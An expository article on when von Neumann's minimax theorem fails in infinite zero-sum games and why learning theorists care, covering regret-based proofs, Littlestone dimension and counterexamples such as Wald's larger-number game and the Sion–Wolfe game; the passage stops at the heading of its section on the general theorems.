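# When the minimax theorem fails for infinite zero-sum games, and what replaces it in learning theory

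## Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and what the minimax theorem says

In a zero-sum game between two players, one player gains whatever the other loses. Two-handed poker and penalty kicks are examples, and so is choosing a prediction rule that has to hold up against the worst data an opponent could supply. The central result about these games is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928) for games with finitely many strategies. He showed that a player who has to reveal a plan before the opponent moves is at no disadvantage if both players may randomise.

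When the players have infinitely many strategies, the disadvantage of moving first can return. This is an obstacle in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a procedure can predict from examples. Many proofs there begin by reversing the order in which a learner and an adversary move, and the learner often has infinitely many rules to choose from.

### Announcing first

A game consists of a set A of pure strategies for player 1, a set B of pure strategies for player 2, and a payoff u(a, b) for every pair. Player 1 picks a, player 2 picks b, neither sees the other's choice, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount u(a, b). Player 1 is therefore the maximiser and player 2 the minimiser. A small example has two pure strategies on each side:

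| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 |

Suppose player 1 has to announce a row first. After Top, player 2 answers Right and pays 1, and after Bottom, player 2 answers Left and pays nothing, so player 1 announces Top and receives 1. If player 2 has to announce a column first instead, Left costs 3 and Right costs 2, so player 2 announces Right and pays 2, which is 1 more than when player 1 goes first.

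A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. The player fixes the odds and leaves the actual move to a random draw. If player 1 uses the mixed strategy p and player 2 uses q, the expected payoff is

u(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) u(a, b), summed over all a and b.

Suppose player 1 announces a fair coin toss between Top and Bottom. The expected payment is ½·3 + ½·0 = 1.5 against Left and ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5 against Right, so knowing the odds doesn't help player 2. If player 2 instead goes first and announces Left with probability ¼ and Right with probability ¾, Top earns ¼·3 + ¾·1 = 1.5 and Bottom earns ¼·0 + ¾·2 = 1.5. Randomizing therefore closes the gap between 1 and 2, provided the players announce only the odds and not the outcome of the draw.

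The general definitions follow the same two scenarios. The lower value of a game is the most player 1 can guarantee when player 1 must announce a mixed strategy first, and the upper value is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 when player 2 must announce first:

lower value = sup over p of inf over q of u(p, q)

upper value = inf over q of sup over p of u(p, q)

Here sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound of a set of numbers. It is the maximum if the set has one, and otherwise the number that members of the set approach from below. The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound. The player who moves second loses nothing by using only pure strategies, because u(p, q) is a weighted average of the numbers u(p, b), and an average can't be smaller than all the numbers in it.

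When strategy sets are infinite, we have to decide which distributions count as mixed strategies. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, allows those that give positive probability to at most countably many pure strategies, so that every expected payoff is an ordinary sum. Learning theory often uses a smaller family, the mixed strategies with finite support, which give positive probability to only finitely many pure strategies.

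One half of the comparison between the two values holds in every game, finite or infinite. Weak duality is the statement that the lower value never exceeds the upper value, and its proof takes one line. For any p and any q,

inf over b of u(p, b) ≤ u(p, q) ≤ sup over a of u(a, q),

and since the left end does not involve q and the right end does not involve p, taking the supremum over p on the left and the infimum over q on the right preserves the inequality. The argument needs only that each pair (p, q) has one definite expected payoff. (That sounds like a formality, but it fails for some of the more exotic strategies that mathematicians have brought in to repair infinite games.)

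### Equality, near-optimal play and optimal play

Von Neumann's theorem, in its game form, is that when A and B are finite, the lower value equals the upper value and the suprema and infima in the definitions are attained. In infinite games, some of these claims can hold while others fail.

The basic claim is that the lower and upper values are the same number v, called the value of the game. This is the minimax equality. It means that for every ε > 0, player 1 has a mixed strategy that earns at least v − ε in expectation whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's expected payoff to at most v + ε whatever player 1 does. The two statements are equivalent because, by definition, a supremum or infimum can be approached as closely as one likes.

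The existence of optimal strategies is a stronger claim, since it requires each player to have a single mixed strategy that guarantees v exactly. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, give an example where the values agree but player 2 has no optimal strategy. In "Guess My Number", both players pick a natural number, and player 1 wins a payoff of 1 exactly when the numbers match. If player 2 picks uniformly from 1 to N, player 1 wins with probability at most 1/N. Player 2 can make N as large as they like, so both values are 0. But every probability distribution over the natural numbers gives some number a positive probability, and player 1 can pick that number, so no strategy for player 2 guarantees 0.

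This cannot happen in finite games. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) points out that the set of distributions over a finite set is compact, which here means closed and bounded, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum and minimum. In Guess My Number, the uniform distribution over 1 to N does not converge to a probability distribution as N grows, because the probability of each number shrinks to zero and the limiting probabilities therefore sum to zero instead of one.

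For most purposes in learning theory, it does not matter if the optimum is not attained, because an error bound that holds up to every ε > 0 is as good as an exact one. A gap between the two values is a more serious problem, because an argument that switches the order of play then reaches a false conclusion.

### A proof by repeated play

Freund and Schapire found a proof of the minimax theorem for finite games that uses a learning algorithm. It suits this subject better than the older proofs because it shows exactly where the argument uses finiteness.

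The proof relies on regret. Zhao and de Raaij (2026), in *Minimax Theorem via No-Regret Learning*, introduce the idea with a commuter who picks a route every morning. The commuter's regret is the time they would have saved by knowing the best route from the start. In a repeated game, a learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

Suppose player 2 is the learner and has n pure strategies, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 (one can rescale any finite game to fit), and the players meet for T rounds. Player 2 uses the multiplicative weights algorithm, which keeps a weight on each pure strategy, starting at 1. In round j player 2 plays the mixed strategy qⱼ, which gives each pure strategy b a probability proportional to its weight, and player 1 answers with some aⱼ. Player 2 then multiplies the weight of each b by exp(−η·u(aⱼ, b)), where η is a small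 positive constant, so strategies that would have given player 1 a higher payoff lose weight faster.

With η = √(8 ln n / T), the learner's regret is at most √((T/2) ln n). This standard bound holds even when the opponent chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's current distribution. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) states the bound in this form, which its proof needs.

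The derivation is short. Let Wⱼ be the total weight after round j, so that W₀ = n. In round j the total shrinks by the factor Σ qⱼ(b) exp(−η·u(aⱼ, b)), and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about random quantities that stay between 0 and 1, bounds this factor by exp(−η·u(aⱼ, qⱼ) + η²/8). Multiplying over all rounds gives

W_T ≤ n · exp(−η·(player 2's total payment) + η²T/8).

W_T is also at least the weight of the best strategy, exp(−η·(that strategy's total payment)). Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that the regret is at most ln n / η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, and their sum is √((T/2) ln n).

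Let player 1 pick a best response aⱼ to qⱼ in every round j. Let q̄ be the average of player 2's mixed strategies over the T rounds, and let p̄ be the mixed strategy that plays each a with probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which player 1 picked it. The theorem follows from five comparisons.

1. The upper value is at most the maximum over a of u(a, q̄), because q̄ is one of the strategies player 2 could announce.
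2. That maximum is at most the average over rounds of the maximum of u(a, qⱼ), because one fixed reply to all the rounds cannot beat a separate best reply to each.
3. This last average equals player 2's average payment, because player 1 did reply optimally in every round.
4. Player 2's average payment is at most the minimum over b of u(p̄, b) plus the average regret, by the definition of regret.
5. The minimum over b of u(p̄, b) is at most the lower value, because p̄ is one of the strategies player 1 could announce.

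The upper value therefore exceeds the lower value by at most the average regret, √(ln n / (2T)), which is about 0.015 when n = 100 and T = 10,000. The gap between the two values does not depend on T, and the bound goes to zero as T grows, so the gap is at most zero. By weak duality it cannot be negative, so it must be zero.

In the small table above, player 2 starts with even odds, against which Top earns 2 and Bottom earns 1, so player 1 plays Top. Player 2 then loses 3 with Left and only 1 with Right, so the probability of Left falls. Once it drops below ¼, Bottom becomes the better reply. Player 2 then loses nothing with Left and 2 with Right, so the probability of Left rises again. It ends up hovering around ¼. Each Top lowers the odds of Left by as much as each Bottom raises them, so player 1 must play the two rows about equally often. These proportions are the optimal strategies, though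 neither player has computed them.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook that gives much the same chain of inequalities, describes it as crucial that the regret bound holds for any losses, including ones chosen by an adversary. Player 1's reply in each round depends on what player 2 has just done, so a guarantee that covered only random or predetermined losses would not support the fourth comparison.

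### Where finiteness enters

The number of player 2's strategies, n, enters the proof only as the starting weight W₀ = n, and the number of rounds that guarantees a given gap grows in proportion to ln n. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 after 3,466 rounds when n = 2, 23,026 when n = 100 and 69,078 when n is a million. The number of player 1's strategies does not appear in the proof. If A is infinite, player 1 may have no exact best response, but a response within δ of the best is enough and adds δ to the gap.

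So the minimax equality holds whenever at least one player has finitely many pure strategies (for a finite A, exchange the roles). Even then, a player may have no optimal strategy. If player 2 has a single strategy and player 1 earns 1 − 1/a by naming the positive integer a, the value is 1, but no strategy of player 1 achieves it.

The number of rounds needed to find the value by repeated play must depend on the number of strategies. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that, for any deterministic learning procedures the two players adopt, some m-by-n game keeps them from converging quickly. After H ≥ log₂ min{m, n} rounds of that game, one player could still improve on the average strategies by at least log₂(min{m, n}) / (24H). Only the size of the smaller strategy set enters the bound, which fits the observation that one finite side is enough. As the number of rounds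 grows, the bound falls far below √(ln n / (2T)), so it does not rule out faster procedures.

When B is infinite, ln n is infinite and the bound is useless. The equality can still hold, as it does in Guess My Number, where both players have infinitely many strategies. The five comparisons need a learner whose average regret tends to zero, and multiplicative weights on a finite list is only one way to get one. For prediction problems, learning theorists have worked out which infinite sets of strategies admit such a learner, and their regret bounds use a combinatorial dimension in place of ln n.

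### Hypothesis classes and two dimensions

In a yes-or-no prediction problem, each instance in a set X has a label, 0 or 1. A hypothesis is a function from X to {0, 1}, and a hypothesis class is a set of such functions that a learner competes with or chooses from. In the corresponding game, player 1 picks an instance x and a label y, and player 2 (the learner) picks a hypothesis h. The learner loses 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. In online prediction the players repeat this for T rounds, and the learner's regret is its expected number of mistakes minus the number made by the best single hypothesis in the class. For a class of n hypotheses, the learner can keep its regret to at most √((T/2) ln n).

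A learner can compete with a class of functions without having to choose its own functions from that class. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate this with the singletons over the natural numbers, the functions that equal 1 at one number and 0 everywhere else. If the learner must choose a singleton in each round without randomising, the adversary can make it err every time by presenting the number where that singleton equals 1, with label 0. A learner that may also use the all-zero function errs at most once when the labels come from some singleton. Randomising over singletons also helps, and against all-zero labels the learner is then playing as player 2 in Guess My Number.

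The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension and the Littlestone dimension both measure how rich a class of hypotheses is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which the class realises every pattern of labels. The Littlestone dimension uses a complete binary tree, in which each node carries an instance and the two branches below it stand for the labels 0 and 1. It is the depth of the deepest such tree where, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis in the class fits the labels along it. If a class realises every pattern on d points, we can build such a tree of depth d by putting the first point at the top, the second at every node of the next level and so on. The Littlestone dimension is therefore never smaller than the VC dimension.

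It can be much larger, and the standard example is the class of thresholds on the integers. For each integer k, let h_k(x) be 1 if x ≥ k and 0 otherwise. A single point x can get either label, since h_x(x) = 1 and h_{x+1}(x) = 0. No threshold gives 1 at x and 0 at y when x < y, so the VC dimension is 1.

The Littlestone dimension can be illustrated by an adversary running a binary search on the eight thresholds k = 1, …, 8. The adversary first asks about x = 4. The label 1 leaves k between 1 and 4, and the label 0 leaves k between 5 and 8. The adversary next asks about 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, and then about 1, 3, 5 or 7. After three questions, each of the eight possible sequences of answers fits exactly one threshold, so the tree of questions has depth 3. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, prove that c thresholds have Littlestone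 dimension exactly log₂ c, rounded down, so a million thresholds have dimension 19. There are infinitely many integer thresholds, so the whole class has infinite dimension.

If some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels, the best deterministic learner's worst-case number of mistakes is the Littlestone dimension or the number of rounds, whichever is smaller. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) states this theorem of Littlestone's and adds that randomising reduces the number of mistakes by at most a factor of 2. On the integer thresholds, the adversary can therefore make a deterministic learner err in every round by walking down the tree and always giving the label that the learner did not predict.

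The same class is easy to learn from random data. A class can be learned from independent random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and against an adversary exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) describes the classes that meet the second condition as "somewhat contrived". That seems fair for infinite classes, since even the class of single cut-offs on a line, which are about the simplest rules there are, doesn't meet it. Finite Littlestone dimension also matters where there is no adversary. According to *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026), it determines which classes can be learned under approximate differential privacy, which protects individual records in the data, and which formulas logicians call stable.

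### Why learning theorists exchange the order of play

It is easier to respond to a known distribution than to beat every adversary. In the upper value, the learner announces first and needs one randomised rule that does well on every instance. In the lower value, the adversary announces a distribution over instances, and the learner only has to find one hypothesis that does well on average under it, which sampling and ordinary statistics can do. If the two values are equal, solving the easier problem for every distribution also solves the harder one. Freund and Schapire's example is boosting, which converts a weak learning method into a strong one. Suppose that for every distribution over a finite set of instances, some hypothesis in a finite class errs with probability at most 40%. By the minimax theorem, there is a single distribution over hypotheses that errs with probability at most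 40% on each instance. A vote weighted by that distribution gives the correct label at least 60% of the weight on every instance, so it is always correct on that set. A course at MIT teaches this step as the "minimax swap" and uses it to derive minimax theorems from learning algorithms and learning algorithms from minimax theorems. This is not circular, because the regret bound for multiplicative weights has its own proof.

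Learning theorists also use the minimax equality when the distribution they want does not exist. Chase and Mehalel look for a distribution over the hypotheses in a class that, at every instance, rarely disagrees with a certain target prediction. If there is none, the minimax equality implies that there is a distribution over instances under which every hypothesis disagrees with the target noticeably often. From that distribution they draw a finite list of instances such that each hypothesis disagrees with the target on at least one of them, and they use the list to split the class into simpler pieces. Because the class may be infinite, von Neumann's theorem is not enough, and they rely on an extension by Hanneke and colleagues that requires a finite Littlestone dimension. The extension does not cover the class of integer thresholds, which has infinite Littlestone dimension. That class contains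 the larger number game, in which each player names a positive integer and the larger wins, and the value of this game depends on who chooses first.

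## Games in which the equality fails

Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory, published the larger number game in 1945, and it is now the standard counterexample. Holzman gives ties to player 1, so when player 1 names s and player 2 names t, the payoff u(s, t) is 1 if s ≥ t and 0 otherwise. The payoff matrix is an infinite triangle of ones and zeros:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
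| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

In the larger-number game, a player who has to announce a single number first loses, because the opponent can pick a higher one. Randomising removed the disadvantage of going first in the two-by-two game of the previous section, but it doesn't help at all here.

### The larger number game

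Suppose player 1 announces a uniform draw from 1 to 100. Player 2 names 101 and always wins. Player 1 might instead use a distribution with no upper limit, such as naming s with probability 2^(−s). Player 2 then names 11, and player 1 wins only by drawing 11 or more, which has probability 1/1024. A heavier tail doesn't help either. If s has probability 1/(s(s + 1)), the average number drawn is infinite, but the chance of drawing t or more is still only 1/t. Player 2 can name 1,001, and player 1 then wins with probability 1/1001.

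The general argument uses only the fact that the probabilities in a mixed strategy add up to 1. Given any p and any ε > 0, some finite t satisfies

p(1) + p(2) + … + p(t − 1) > 1 − ε.

If player 2 names that t, player 1 wins with probability below ε, so player 1 can guarantee nothing and the lower value is 0. If player 2 must instead announce a mixed strategy q first, player 1 can name an s large enough that q(1) + … + q(s) > 1 − ε and win with probability above 1 − ε. The upper value is therefore 1, and the gap between the two values is the largest possible with payoffs between 0 and 1.

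The tie rule makes no difference, because the second mover can choose a number large enough to exceed the first mover's with probability greater than 1 − ε, for any ε > 0. A tie then has probability less than ε, so changing its payoff to anything between 0 and 1 changes the expected payoff by less than ε. This argument requires infinitely many numbers. If the rules capped the numbers at N, both players would name N and the tie rule would decide the outcome.

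In Wald's own version, the payoffs are 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. With ordinary mixed strategies, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1, although the symmetry between the players would suggest a value of 0. *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (Capraro, 2011) recovers the value 0, but only by admitting finitely additive strategies and limiting which of them the players may use.

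The proof by repeated play from the previous section fails here because it needs the learner's average regret to tend to zero in order to compare the learner's loss with the lower value. Let player 2 be the learner, and in each round let player 1 answer the learner's current distribution with a number that wins with probability at least 0.99. After T rounds the learner's total expected loss is at least 0.99T, while any single number larger than all of player 1's would have lost nothing. The average regret is therefore at least 0.99 for every learning algorithm and every T.

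The same thing happens with the integer thresholds, where the hypothesis h_k gives label 1 to every x ≥ k. If the adversary always uses the label 0, a learner who picks h_k errs exactly when x ≥ k, and this is the larger number game with ties going to player 1. Allowing both labels changes the numbers but does not close the gap:

- **The adversary announces first.** The learner can pick a threshold so high that nearly all the instances get label 0, or so low that nearly all get label 1, and match whichever label is more common. The error is then at most ½, plus an amount the learner can make as small as it likes. The adversary can also force an error of ½ by tossing a fair coin for the label of a single instance. The lower value is ½.
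- **The learner announces first.** Whatever distribution over thresholds the learner announces, the adversary picks an x above nearly all of them and labels it 0. The learner errs with probability close to 1, so the upper value is 1.

Exchanging the order of play in this game would imply that some random threshold errs only about half the time on every labelled instance, but no such random threshold exists. A coin toss between "always 0" and "always 1" would achieve this error rate, but those two rules are limits of thresholds and are not in the class.

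### Other games on the integers

Holzman shows that the lower value is 0 in any game where player 1 either wins or loses, player 2 has infinitely many pure strategies, and each pure strategy of player 1 beats only finitely many of them. The larger number game is one such game. For any mixed strategy p that player 1 announces and any ε > 0, some finite set of player 1's pure strategies has total probability more than 1 − ε. These beat only finitely many of player 2's strategies, so player 2 can pick one that none of them beats, and player 1 then wins with probability less than ε.

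Guess My Number, the matching game in which player 1 wins only by naming player 2's number, meets this condition, since each number beats exactly one number. Its lower value is 0, as in the larger number game, but its upper value is also 0, because player 2 can draw uniformly from 1 to N and make player 1's chance of naming the exact number arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough N. The same draw fails in the larger number game, where player 1 can answer with N and win every time.

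In the matching game, player 2 has no optimal strategy and, as Holzman notes, may have no best reply even when moving second. If player 1 announces the distribution 2^(−s), player 2 loses an expected 2^(−t) by naming t, and naming t + 1 always gives a smaller expected loss. The minimax equality still holds, because player 2 can bring the expected loss as close to 0 as desired in either order of play.

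Dulmage and Peck, in *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, reach a similar conclusion about an infinite version of hide and seek. They call the bounded game "dull since its value is zero" and turn to unbounded payoffs, which can make the value positive. Suppose that in the matching game player 1 receives 2^n when both players name n. If player 1 names n with probability 2^(−n), the expected payoff is 2^(−t) · 2^t = 1 against every number t that player 2 could name. If player 2 uses the same distribution, the expected payment is 1 against every number s that player 1 could name. The value is therefore 1, and both players have optimal strategies, because player 2 loses more when matched on a larger number.

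The gap can be smaller than in the larger number game. In Holzman's two-chain game, player 2 picks an element from one of two separate copies of the positive integers, C₁ and C₂. Player 1 picks one of the copies and a number n, and wins if player 2's element is among the first n of that copy or is the n-th element of the other copy. A pure strategy of player 1 with number n beats at most n + 1 elements, so the lower value is 0.

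If player 2 announces first, at least one of the copies has probability ½ or more. Player 1 picks that copy and an n large enough to cover all but ε of its probability, and wins with probability at least ½ − ε. The upper value is therefore at least ½. It is exactly ½ because player 2 can toss a fair coin to choose the copy and then draw uniformly from its first N elements. Player 1 then wins with probability at most ½ on the copy they picked, plus 1/(2N) for the single element they cover on the other copy, which vanishes as N grows. With k copies, the same reasoning gives an upper value of 1/k, so the gap can be arbitrarily small but is never zero.

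In the two-chain game, the single element on the other copy ensures that no strategy of player 1 does at least as well as another against every choice by player 2. For example, raising n from 5 to 6 gains the sixth element of the chosen copy but loses the fifth element of the other. In the larger number game, by contrast, each higher number does at least as well as every lower one, whatever player 2 does. The two-chain game shows that a gap can exist without an endless sequence of improving strategies like this.

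### The Sion–Wolfe game

A game on a closed interval such as [0, 1] can lack a value even though probability cannot escape to infinity there. Jean Ville, a French mathematician, gave an early example in 1938. As *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* describes it, each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and tries to outbid the other, but Ville changed the payoff for bidding 1, the maximum, so that another bid is always better. Neither player wants to bid 1, and there is no largest number below 1, so the game behaves like the larger number game. Dresher and McKinsey (1948), in *Ville's Example of a Game Without a Strategic Saddle-Point*, a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, used the example to show that Ville had been right to qualify von Neumann's theorem.

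Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a less contrived game in 1957. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff to player 1 is

- 1 if y < x or y > x + ½,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½,
- −1 if x < y < x + ½.

The rule is easier to understand as a Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their forces among battlefields and the larger force takes each field. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* describes the Sion–Wolfe game as a Blotto game with two battlefields and a head start for one player. Player 1 sends x to field A and 1 − x to field B. Player 2 sends y to A and 1 − y to B, and already has half a unit on B. Player 1 takes A if x > y, and takes B if 1 − x > (1 − y) + ½, which is the same as y > x + ½. Player 1 gains 1 by taking either field and loses 1 if player 2 takes both. If player 2 takes one field and the other is tied, the payoff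 is 0.

Suppose player 1 announces that they will choose x = 0, x = ½ or x = 1, each with probability 1/3. The table gives the payoff for every possible reply.

| Player 2's y | x = 0 | x = ½ | x = 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| between 0 and ½ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| between ½ and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/3 whatever player 2 does. Suppose player 2 announces a mixed strategy that plays y = ¼ with probability 1/7, y = ½ with probability 2/7 and y = 1 with probability 4/7.

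| Player 1's x | y = ¼ | y = ½ | y = 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| between 0 and ¼ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| ¼ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2/7 |
| between ¼ and ½ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| between ½ and 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

Player 2 can keep the payoff at or below 3/7. These two checks show that the lower value is at least 1/3 and the upper value is at most 3/7, so the two values could still be equal. To prove a gap, we must also show that neither player can do better when announcing first. Both proofs cover every probability distribution on the interval.

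For the lower value, let player 1 announce a distribution p.

- If p gives the points below ½ a total probability of at most 1/3, player 2 answers y = 1. Player 1 then gains only when x is below ½, so the expected payoff is at most 1/3.
- If p gives them more than 1/3, then some point y slightly below ½ has more than 1/3 of the probability strictly below it. Player 2 answers with that y, wins against every smaller x, and concedes at most 1 to each of the others. The expected payoff is below 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

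So player 1 cannot guarantee more than 1/3, and the lower value is exactly 1/3.

For the upper value, let player 2 announce a distribution q.

- If q gives the point 1 a probability of at most 4/7, player 1 answers x = 1, which gains 1 against every other y. The expected payoff is at least 3/7.
- If q gives the point 1 more than 4/7 and the points below ½ at most 1/7 in total, player 1 answers x = 0. This gains 1 against y = 1 and loses only against points below ½, so the expected payoff is above 4/7 − 1/7 = 3/7.
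- If q gives the point 1 more than 4/7 and the points below ½ more than 1/7, player 1 answers with an x just below ½. This beats y = 1 and nearly all the probability below ½, which together come to more than 5/7. The rest is less than 2/7, so the expected payoff is above 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7 once x is close enough to ½.

The upper value is therefore exactly 3/7, and the gap is 2/21, or about 0.095.

In both proofs, the second mover's decisive reply is a point just below ½. In the Blotto version, if player 2 sends everything to A, player 1 needs more than half a unit on B to overcome the head start, so x has to be below ½. Player 1 also wants x as large as possible, to take A from an opponent who sent only a moderate force there. Player 2 benefits from choosing y just below ½ because this wins B whatever player 1 does and takes A from every smaller x. Both players therefore want to be as close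 to ½ as possible without reaching it, and whoever moves second can always get closer.

If we restrict both players to the points ½ − 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and equal numbers give a draw. This is Wald's game embedded in the unit square.

The equality fails in these games for two reasons. In the larger number game and the two-chain game, probability escapes to infinity, so the first mover's successive improvements do not converge to any mixed strategy. In Ville's game and the Sion–Wolfe game, the payoff jumps at a point that the players want to approach without reaching. Strategies that approach ½ from below converge to ½, but playing ½ does not earn the limit of their payoffs. Against y = 1, for example, every x below ½ earns 1, but x = ½ earns 0.

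The Sion–Wolfe gap disappears, however, with any small change to the ½ in the payoff rule. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* replaces the ½ with a number α. The game then has the value 1/3 when α is between ½ and 1, and the value ½ when α is between 1/3 and ½.

The reason is that the players' two ceilings coincide only at ½. To keep field B safe, player 2 has to stay below α, and to take field B from an opponent who sends everything to A, player 1 has to stay below 1 − α. If α is larger than ½, player 2 can bid between 1 − α and α, where player 1 cannot outbid player 2 without giving up field B to y = 1. If α is smaller than ½, player 1 has the extra room. A small change in the rules therefore restores the value. Switching to a fine grid of bids does not solve the problem, because the value then depends on how the grid is set up. In the larger number game, by contrast, the gap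 remains under any tie rule.

### No approximate equilibrium

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. One might hope that a game without a value would at least have an approximate equilibrium, which players would have little reason to leave. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. If (p, q) is such a pair, then

sup over a of u(a, q) ≤ u(p, q) + ε ≤ inf over b of u(p, b) + 2ε.

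The left end is at least the upper value, because q is one of the strategies player 2 could announce. The infimum on the right is at most the lower value, because p is one of the strategies player 1 could announce. The gap between the upper and lower values is therefore at most 2ε, so a game with a positive gap has no ε-equilibrium for any ε smaller than half the gap.

Conversely, if the game has a value v, then for every ε > 0 player 1 has a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least v − ε, and player 2 has one that keeps the payoff to at most v + ε. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by leaving that pair. A two-person zero-sum game therefore has a value exactly when it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, a theorem that *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* credits to Stef Tijs (1977).

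In the Sion–Wolfe game, half of the gap is 1/21, or about 0.048, so there is no ε-equilibrium for any smaller ε. In the larger number game, half of the gap is ½, and a ½-equilibrium exists in which player 1 names 2 and player 2 tosses a fair coin between 1 and 3. Each player wins half the time, but either could win for certain by switching to 3 while the other's strategy stayed the same, since player 1 wins ties. This pair of strategies is hardly stable, but no other pair in the game is an ε-equilibrium for a smaller ε.

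## Conditions from topology: compactness, continuity and convexity

In each game without a value in the previous section, the first mover's improving strategies either go off to infinity or approach a strategy at which the payoff jumps. The classical minimax theorems for infinite games rule out both by requiring a compact strategy set, so that a sequence of improving strategies has a limit point in the set, and a payoff that does not jump against the player at that limit. They also require a form of convexity, which holds automatically when players randomise.

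### The three conditions

A set is compact if it has the finite intersection property, meaning that any collection of closed subsets with no common point includes a finite number of subsets with no common point. The positive integers are not compact, because the sets {1, 2, 3, …}, {2, 3, 4, …}, {3, 4, 5, …} and so on have no common member, yet any finite number of them do. The interval from 0 to ½ without its right endpoint fails in the same way, because the pieces running from ½ − 1/n up to ½ have no common point. If we add ½, it belongs to every piece, and the interval is compact, like every closed and bounded set of real numbers.

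A payoff is lower semicontinuous in player 2's strategy if, for every strategy a of player 1 and every number c, the set of b with u(a, b) ≤ c is closed. When a sequence of player 2's strategies converges, and the losses also converge, the loss at the limiting strategy is then at most the limit of the losses. A lower semicontinuous function always attains its minimum on a compact set. Without lower semicontinuity, the minimum may not be attained. Suppose player 2 picks y between 0 and 1 and loses |y − ½|, except that the loss at y = ½ is 1. Player 2 can bring the loss as close to 0 as they like but never reach it. If the loss at ½ were −1 instead, the payoff would be lower semicontinuous and y = ½ would be player 2's best choice.

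Upper semicontinuity is the corresponding condition for player 1. It requires the set of a with u(a, b) ≥ c to be closed, so that player 1 never loses by moving to the limit of a sequence of actions. A function that is both upper and lower semicontinuous is continuous.

A payoff u is quasi-convex in player 2's strategy if, for every a and c, the set of b with u(a, b) ≤ c is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. For example, the function √|y| on the interval from −1 to 1 is quasi-convex because, for c ≥ 0, it is at most c exactly when y lies between −c² and c². It isn't convex, since its value at y = ½ is about 0.71, above the average of its values at 0 and 1, which is 0.5. The matching condition for player 1 is quasi-concavity, which requires the set of a with u(a, b) ≥ c to be convex for every b and c.

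### What randomising supplies

Let player 1 pick x and player 2 pick y, both in [0, 1], with payoff (x − y)² to player 1. The sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, but the outcome in pure strategies depends on who announces first. If player 1 announces x, player 2 copies it and the payoff is 0. If player 2 announces y, the best choice is ½, which limits player 1 to ¼, reached at x = 0 or x = 1.

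The payoff is convex in y, which suits player 2, but it is not quasi-concave in x. Against y = ½, player 1 earns at least 0.09 when x ≤ 0.2 or x ≥ 0.8, and these are two separate pieces. Player 1 would like to be at both ends at once, and a coin toss between 0 and 1 comes close to that. It earns

½·y² + ½·(1 − y)² = ¼ + (y − ½)²,

which is at least ¼ for every y. Player 2 can still hold player 1 to ¼ by choosing ½, so the value is ¼, and player 2 doesn't need to randomise.

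In every game, any weighted average of two mixed strategies is a mixed strategy, so the mixed strategies form a convex set. The expected payoff u(p, q) is linear in p and in q, so it is both quasi-convex and quasi-concave in each.

Mixing also preserves compactness. A sequence of distributions converges to p if the average of every continuous function under those distributions converges to its average under p. (This is the weak* topology, which *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* describes as the standard choice since 1952.) If we cut [0, 1] into ten pieces, any sequence of distributions on the interval has a subsequence along which the probability of each piece approaches a limit. The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so their limits do too. Repeating this with a hundred pieces, then a thousand and so on, produces a limiting distribution with total probability 1. Some probability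 just below a cutting point may end up exactly on it, but this doesn't affect the average of a continuous function.

This procedure fails on the positive integers because any division into finitely many pieces leaves at least one infinite piece, where strategies can shift probability to larger and larger numbers. Raghavan's survey chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* attributes the minimax theorem's failure in the larger number game partly to this lack of compactness.

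### The theorems

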